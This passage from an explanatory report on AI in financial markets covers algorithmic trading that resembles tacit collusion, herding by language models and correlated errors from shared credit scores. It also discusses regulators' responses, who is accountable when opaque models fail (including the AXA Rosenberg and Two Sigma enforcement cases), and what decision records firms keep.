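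When random trading by others obscured the price, a bias in how the algorithms learned led them to hold back. If a large order happened to lose a lot of money, the algorithm lowered its estimate of how profitable that size was and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. When a large order made a lucky profit, the algorithm repeated it until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Over time, both algorithms came to undervalue large orders. An auditor who examined only one of them would find cautious trading and a record of losses on large orders, but no sign of coordination.

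Investors on the other side of the trades get worse prices whether or not this is called collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, reasonably objects to the word because it implies a secret agreement.

Real markets may not behave like the simulations. The algorithms took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one trade a second, even 20 million would take more than three years of trading days, though firms can train their software faster in simulated markets. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that a newer type of algorithm could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the algorithms had also learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. However, these algorithms set prices for goods in a market without random shocks. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a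 critical review, points out that some earlier findings of this kind did not hold when noise was added. Nobody has yet shown the effect in records of real trading.

### Whether language models follow the herd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people. Each model received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

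In the basic version of such experiments, following the crowd is a mistake. Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each hint is right 70% of the time. After one trader buys, the price should rise to about 70. A second trader with a bad hint should sell, because the two hints cancel and the asset is worth only 50 to her. People in the original experiments seldom copied the crowd, but they often made other mistakes, such as not trading or selling after others had bought, despite a good hint. The language models relied mainly on their hints and made better decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee could still make them herd by instructing them to maximise profit in settings where copying others is profitable.

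In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language models roles such as value investor or market maker in a simulated stock market. The models kept to their roles, and bubbles sometimes formed. This suggests that a popular set of instructions could make many agents trade alike.

The herding experiments gave each model an independent hint, so they leave out the danger of shared errors. Real agents may read the same news with the same underlying model, and could then move as a herd without imitating each other. If 11 traders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 8% of the time. If all 11 use the same model and always make the same errors, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a market can cope with traders' random errors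 and still be vulnerable to shared ones.

### One score used by many lenders

Shared errors cause a similar problem in lending. Imagine five lenders that each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same score and cut-off, all five will refuse one in ten. Each lender's validation report and adverse action notices would look the same in both cases.

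A shared score can still be worth having if it is more accurate. If it cut wrongful refusals from 10% to 5%, each lender would make half as many mistakes, but every lender would refuse the same 5% of good applicants, shutting them out of the market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that decisions across a market can get worse when every firm adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's previous method.

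American mortgage lending has long relied on FICO scores, partly because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many of the loans, required them. In July 2025 their regulator said lenders could use a VantageScore model instead. A second score helps applicants whom the first one misjudges. It helps much less when a credit bureau has mixed up an applicant's file, since both scores would use the same wrong data. A human reviewer who asks that applicant for bank statements may help more, because the statements are evidence that the other lenders did not have.

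### What the authorities say they cannot see

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system as a whole, warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress. It also worried that a flaw in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 raised a similar concern about trading and recommended reviewing circuit breakers and collecting more information from hedge funds and other firms outside the banking system.

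The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among its main concerns about AI in November 2024. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked common definitions and good data on firms' suppliers.

These warnings describe what could happen, and none of the three bodies has identified a market crash caused by firms using the same AI model. The available surveys cannot show how close such a crash might be, because their questions are mostly about whether a firm uses AI and for what purpose. Two firms that report using AI to forecast prices might make identical or opposite trades in a crisis.

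### Comparing the remedies

**Stress tests across firms** address the problem most directly. In an ordinary test, each volatility fund would pass by showing that it could sell $500 million in a day if everyone else traded normally. In a joint test, the supervisor would add up the $100 billion of sales, estimate how far prices would fall, and ask every fund what it would do next. The Bank of England ran an exercise of this kind with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, and published the results in November 2024. It found that some funds expected to borrow more from banks in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend, which neither side's own planning would have revealed. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed around AI. Joint tests are limited because people predict what their firm would do, which may differ from what its software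 does.

Reporting shared models and suppliers is cheaper. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. These registers can show that 200 firms depend on the same company, which matters if its systems fail or it releases a faulty update, but not whether those firms would sell on the same day. Firms can end up with similar portfolios even when they build their own models, as rival firms had by August 2007.

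That history also weakens the case for simply requiring firms to use different models. Different models trained on the same data may still make the same trades, and funds that share a model can behave differently if their settings differ. If half of the 200 volatility funds used a slower measure that reached only 12.5% in the first week, those funds would cut their exposure to 80%, and first-week sales would fall from $100 billion to $70 billion. The other $30 billion might be sold later, giving buyers more time to arrive. A regulator would find it hard to require a slower measure, since each fund's clients might do better with a faster one.

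Circuit breakers can halt trading without information about any firm's model. The five-second pause in 2010 stopped the fall in the E-Mini. At the time, as The Trade reported, American exchanges had no common mechanism for halting individual shares, and Procter & Gamble fell from $61.91 to $39.37 before closing at $60.95. Regulators have since added one. But a pause helps only if buyers return during it. A volatility fund will still have reason to sell when trading resumes, because its volatility estimate has not fallen. Traders may also rush to sell before a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the stock market for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. It did so on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it.

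A sensible approach would use joint tests to find crowded positions in advance and circuit breakers to limit the damage from any positions the tests miss. Failures like Knight's would still require firm-level limits.

### Data that would settle the dispute

A regulator could test the two views by requiring firms to run the same set of simulated market shocks through copies of their live software that cannot send real orders. Each firm would report what its system tried to buy and sell in the first minute, hour and day. The regulator would add up the orders, estimate their effect on prices, and have the firms repeat the test with the new prices.

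If purchases and sales largely cancelled out and the rounds settled quickly, supporters of firm-by-firm supervision would have good evidence that differences between investors protect the market. If combined sales kept growing while every firm stayed within its limits, the critics would be right. Before starting, the regulator should state how large an imbalance would count as significant, for example sales greater than the market normally absorbs in a day.

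When a supplier updates a model, the regulator could use real trades to test whether the supplier's customers trade more or less alike than before, with firms that use other suppliers as a control. In the EU, order records already identify the algorithm behind each trade, but a regulator would also need to know which supplier's model produced the trading signal.

For credit, a regulator could follow people who applied to several lenders and count how many were refused by all of them. It would then compare that count with the number expected from the applicants' measured risk if the lenders' errors were independent. To learn how many of the people refused everywhere would have repaid, it would again need lenders to make small loans to a random sample of them. No single lender could run this test, because each knows only about its own refusals.

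## Who answers for a decision nobody can explain

Suppose five lenders use the same vendor's credit score, and all five refuse an applicant because a credit bureau has mixed a stranger's missed payments into her file. Seven organisations contributed to the refusals, and most can blame another. The lenders relied on the score, the vendor relied on the file, and the bureau may have relied on badly labelled records from other lenders.

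| Party | What it controls | Example of its own fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model turns data into a score | A coding error, or missing documentation |
| Data supplier | The accuracy of the records | Merging two people's files |
| Firm | The choice of model, the cut-off and the notice | Using a consumer score on small businesses |
| Named manager | Staff, budget and the power to suspend the model | Ignoring a warning that refusals have jumped |
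| Reviewer | One file | Overlooking a bank statement that disproves the missed payments |
| Client | Her own application or mandate | Overstating her income |

In this case the bureau made the original mistake. Under the FCRA, it must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and must investigate a disputed entry, usually within 30 days. The applicant can sue if the bureau fails to do either. The lenders may not have broken any rule, provided they named the missed payments in their notices.

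Responsibility is much harder to assign when nobody can tell which part of the system went wrong. Some think the firm should answer for whatever its model did. Others want a named person to answer as well, or developers to share the liability because only they can see inside the model.

### The firm answers whatever the model did

If the firm is responsible, the applicant does not have to work out which supplier was at fault. The firm chose the system and profits from it, and it can try to recover its losses from the supplier.

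Most financial law already holds firms responsible for the decisions their models make. ECOA requires the lender to give reasons, whoever built the model. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA has consistently told firms that they cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

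Bank regulators apply the same principle to models that banks buy. In guidance from June 2023, separate from SR 26-2, the American banking agencies said that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibilities. The Bank of England expects banks that calculate their capital requirements with internal models to validate vendors' models to the same standards as their own.

However, a firm can be responsible for a decision without owing anyone compensation. Lenders have no general duty to lend, so an applicant who was refused by mistake, but not unlawfully, may get only an apology and a second review. If the firm broke data protection law and the breach harmed the applicant, the GDPR requires the firm to compensate her unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

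Penalties on firms fall mainly on shareholders. The executive who approved the model may have collected a bonus and left before anyone found the fault.

### A named person answers

The United Kingdom's senior managers regime is meant to close this gap. It began with banks in 2016 and has covered most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so a regulator can see who was in charge of, for example, consumer lending.

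A regulator can act against a senior manager under the statutory "duty of responsibility" if it proves that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened; and
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, although lawyers often call this a "reasonable steps" defence, so a manager is not liable simply because a model failed. Suppose a lender's model starts refusing customers unlawfully in March, and a monitoring report shows the problem in April. A manager who suspends the model that week has a strong case, but one who waits until the next scheduled review in September has a weak one, even if she could not have prevented the first refusals.

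Several managers may be responsible for the same system. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, doubts that a manager could escape responsibility for AI in her own business area by pointing to colleagues in charge of technology and risk. The Bank of England also expects banks that use internal models for capital to name a senior manager responsible for model risk as a whole.

The best precedent is the failure of an ordinary computer system at the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on assurances from a supplier in the same banking group without making sure that TSB had checked them well enough. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.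 A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that a credit model is fair could be in a similar position.

### What regulators added in 2026

By January 2026, legal experts were asking the FCA to fill gaps in the regime, because managers could be liable for AI failures without knowing what the rules required (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*). TheCityUK, an industry body, reported that its members wanted clarity about complex supply chains and technology providers that no financial regulator supervises. Some wanted worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

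The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework was sound. No firm argued for changing the accountability model of the senior managers regime, though many were considering how to keep complying as they automated more.

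Mills describes five roles for people as AI takes on more work: an operator who uses AI as a tool, a collaborator who plans and acts alongside it, someone who decides after AI recommends options, someone who approves actions AI has prepared, and someone who only observes it acting within agreed limits. Accountability becomes harder to trace at the most autonomous end of this range, especially if models change over time and firms depend on outside providers and agents. Mills accepts that firms and regulators still have to work out how the regime applies there, and recommends monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules as needed.

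A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) predicted that the regime would stay the same, with some clarification for autonomous AI. The FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October that he was not asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision, contact with firms and AI testing programmes. The examples cover AI that firms build, buy, receive inside another product or give to staff to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding controls afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other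 firms had no formal process for testing and approving AI, so their documentation was incomplete.

The FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin. It wants customers to know when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. It also criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

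Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and seek expert help where they need it. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, objects that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. This criticism is fair as it applies to managers, who can learn from the published summaries that they need information and expertise, but not how far they may rely on a vendor's tests or how quickly they must suspend a model they cannot explain.

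*FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for AI agents, covering their identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability for what they do. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA issued a further statement on agents in November, which stressed transparent communication.

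American derivatives regulation is at an earlier stage. The CFTC has announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technologies, and in October its chair, Michael Selig, asked the industry how the agency should address the growth of AI in derivatives markets. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach that would also account for the risks. A Risk.net headline, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, suggests that binding rules may follow. Such rules would have to establish who is responsible when a client connects her own AI agent to a broker, since the broker did not choose the agent and the agent's developer never saw her instructions.

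### Developers share the liability

A lender that licenses a vendor's scoring model cannot inspect or repair the code. Supporters of developer liability argue that whoever can prevent a fault at the lowest cost should pay for it. If a vendor sells the same faulty model to 50 lenders, one correction by the vendor would do more than 50 separate investigations by the lenders.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 moves towards this position by dividing fault between the system's developer and its deployer, the firm that uses it. Each is responsible for its own duties, so a lender does not breach the statute by leaving out details that the developer never supplied. Applicants cannot sue under the statute and would have to use another law, such as one against discrimination, to recover losses from either company.

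The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make its developer liable without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the extra cost of a loan. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

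In practice, who pays depends largely on the contract. Suppose a vendor charges a lender £200,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. A faulty update wrongly refuses 2,000 applicants, and correcting each case costs £500, or £1 million for all of them. The vendor pays £200,000 and the lender pays the other £800,000. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small lender usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

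Even if only the developer can inspect a model, it may be unable to explain a lender's decision. The vendor of a credit score does not choose the lender's cut-off or policy rules, and the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know that a lender is using it for credit. Access to a model's weights also does not guarantee that anyone understands them. Developers should therefore answer for what they control, such as code, documentation and updates, while the lender remains responsible to the applicant. The applicant would then have one company to pursue, and the lender and developer could argue between themselves about who bears the cost.

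### When the vendor keeps its model secret

Suppose a vendor sends a lender only a score of 585, and the lender's cut-off is 600. "Your score was too low" is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B, and the lender has nothing more specific to offer. It might guess at the reasons from the applicant's file, but it could be wrong. The lender cannot lawfully refuse the applicant on that score alone unless the vendor helps explain it.

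A lender can work out the reasons for a refusal without seeing the vendor's code if its contract lets it submit altered records and it measures how the score changes. This can be expensive. With the inputs sorted into six groups, a full Shapley calculation against 50 applicants who narrowly passed takes about 3,200 runs, so at a penny a run each refusal would cost £32 to explain. The method fails if the vendor adds its own data, such as phone records, because the lender cannot alter inputs it never sees.

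Having the vendor calculate the reasons usually costs less, but the lender then needs a way to check them. The contract can provide for both.

| Problem | Contract term that would solve it |
|---|---|
| The lender receives only a score | Ranked reasons with every score, and the method and reference point used to rank them |
| The lender cannot check the reasons | Permission to submit altered and artificial records in bulk |
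| The vendor adds its own data | A list of the sources, and the values used for each refused applicant |
| The model changes without warning | Notice of each update, time to test it, and the right to keep the old version meanwhile |
| The code is a trade secret | Inspection by an independent expert who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| The vendor closes or ends the contract | A copy of the model and its documentation held by a third party |

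The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, strengthens the lender's position by requiring contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions to give the financial firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. The American guidance of 2023 suggests that banks negotiate rights to audit a supplier and obtain information from it, but does not compel the supplier to agree. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, a court or data protection authority can examine the disputed information if a European applicant challenges a claim of secrecy.

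An annual audit cannot explain a particular refusal unless the auditor can test the version of the model in use that day. If a vendor refuses to provide reasons, test access or an independent inspection, the lender should not use the vendor's score to refuse credit.

### AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

Two of the SEC's cases show that a firm can understand a fault perfectly well and still leave it in place.

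AXA Rosenberg, an investment group based in California, used a quantitative model to build clients' portfolios. In 2007 programmers connected a new risk component to the model's optimiser. The component sent its figures as decimals, while the rest of the model used percentages. A risk of 5%, sent as 0.05, could therefore count as only 0.05%, and the optimiser gave too little weight to risks that many shares had in common.

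An employee found the error in June 2009. According to the SEC's order of February 2011, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and declined to fix it then. The group's chief executive learned of the error that November, but the firm did not tell clients until April 2010, after the SEC announced an inspection. In the meantime, the firm blamed its poor performance on market volatility. The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

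At the New York hedge fund manager Two Sigma, researchers needed no approval to change important model settings in a database that fed live trading. Employees had recognised the problem by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. By then one researcher had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

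The SEC found that some funds and accounts did better by more than $400 million as a result, while others did worse by about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and in January 2025 agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower rules. Both firms settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged the researcher with fraud, alleging he had made the changes to increase his pay.

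Governance failed in both cases, and opaque mathematics was not the main problem. AXA Rosenberg's confusion between decimals and percentages was easy to understand, and so was Knight Capital's missed server once someone had found it. A simple scorecard would have been just as vulnerable to an employee with permission to rewrite it. The complexity of AXA Rosenberg's model may have helped hide the error for its first two years, but it doesn't explain the months of silence that followed.

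### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she barely controls goes wrong, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Critics of named-manager rules fear that firms will appoint someone to take the blame in this way. Green makes a similar objection to relying on human reviewers.

Whether the criticism applies depends on what the manager could have known and done. Suppose a vendor updates a credit model without telling the lender, which receives 1,000 applications every working day. The refusal rate rises from 30% to 38%, or 80 more refusals a day. The manager sees refusal rates only once a month, and by then the model has refused about 1,600 extra applicants.

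If the manager never asked for daily figures or for notice of updates, she could have prevented most of this and should answer for it. If she asked for both and the board refused to pay, much of the responsibility moves to the board. If the contract required notice and the vendor concealed the update, the vendor should bear most of the cost, although she still has to explain why nobody was watching the refusal rate. It doesn't matter in any of these cases whether she could have explained the model's calculations.

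A reviewer usually has little control over how she works. Her employer decides how long she has for each file and whether she may call applicants, so the employer should answer for the errors those conditions cause. She should answer for what she controls, such as approving files without opening them.

The two SEC cases give some support to making a named manager responsible. Barr Rosenberg could be held responsible because the SEC traced the concealment to him. At Two Sigma, the weakness remained for more than four years after employees saw it. If one executive had been personally responsible for access to the models, that person would have had a strong reason to act on the first warning.

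Personal liability can also make people hide mistakes. A manager who expects a fine for every fault may discourage her staff from recording them. The FCA says firms will have to report significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports are more likely to be honest if regulators treat early disclosure as a reasonable step and reserve their harshest penalties for concealment.

### Records that would let an outsider reconstruct a decision

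These arguments about fault depend on what records the firm kept. The table shows the minimum record for a refused mortgage and for an automated purchase of £48,000 of shares.

| Record | Refused mortgage | Share purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact score version, with the date and approver of its last change | The code and settings that set the target and the order |
| Inputs | The application and credit report as they stood that day | Holdings, prices, forecasts and client instructions at that time |
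| Output | A score of 585 | An order to buy 600 units at about £80 |
| Reasons | The notice, with the contributions and reference point behind it | The amount due to drift, forecasts and each restriction |
| Overrides | Who changed or confirmed the result, when and on what evidence | Who released, altered or stopped the order |
| Limits in force | The cut-off of 600 and any policy rules | The tolerance band, order cap and mandate |

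The record must contain the data as they were at the time of the decision. If the credit bureau has since corrected the applicant's file, the model would approve her when rerun on the new file, and the original refusal would look inexplicable.

A firm that uses an AI agent should store the prompts and outputs, as FINRA suggests, and also the documents the agent read, the tools it used, its permissions and who granted them. The firm needs the stored output to establish what the agent did, because rerunning the agent shows only how likely that action was.

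The legal retention period for a record can be shorter than the time allowed for a claim. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, but an applicant can sue under ECOA for five years. A lender could lawfully delete the file in the third year, leaving a court with little to examine if the applicant sued in the fourth. Keeping the file for five years would close this gap. Because the file contains personal data, the lender should restrict access to it after the first few months and delete it when the five years end.

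The firm must also not be able to change its records without being noticed. It can compute a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and give the code to an outside body. This would reveal later tampering, but not information that was false when first recorded.

A supervisor can test a lender's record-keeping by choosing 100 old decisions at random and asking an outsider to reproduce them from the records alone. Storage should not be a major problem. At 200 kilobytes per decision, records for five million applications would take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The old models may be harder to obtain. If a lender uses a vendor's scoring model, its files show the inputs and the resulting score, but nobody can rerun the decision unless the vendor has kept the version of the model that produced it.
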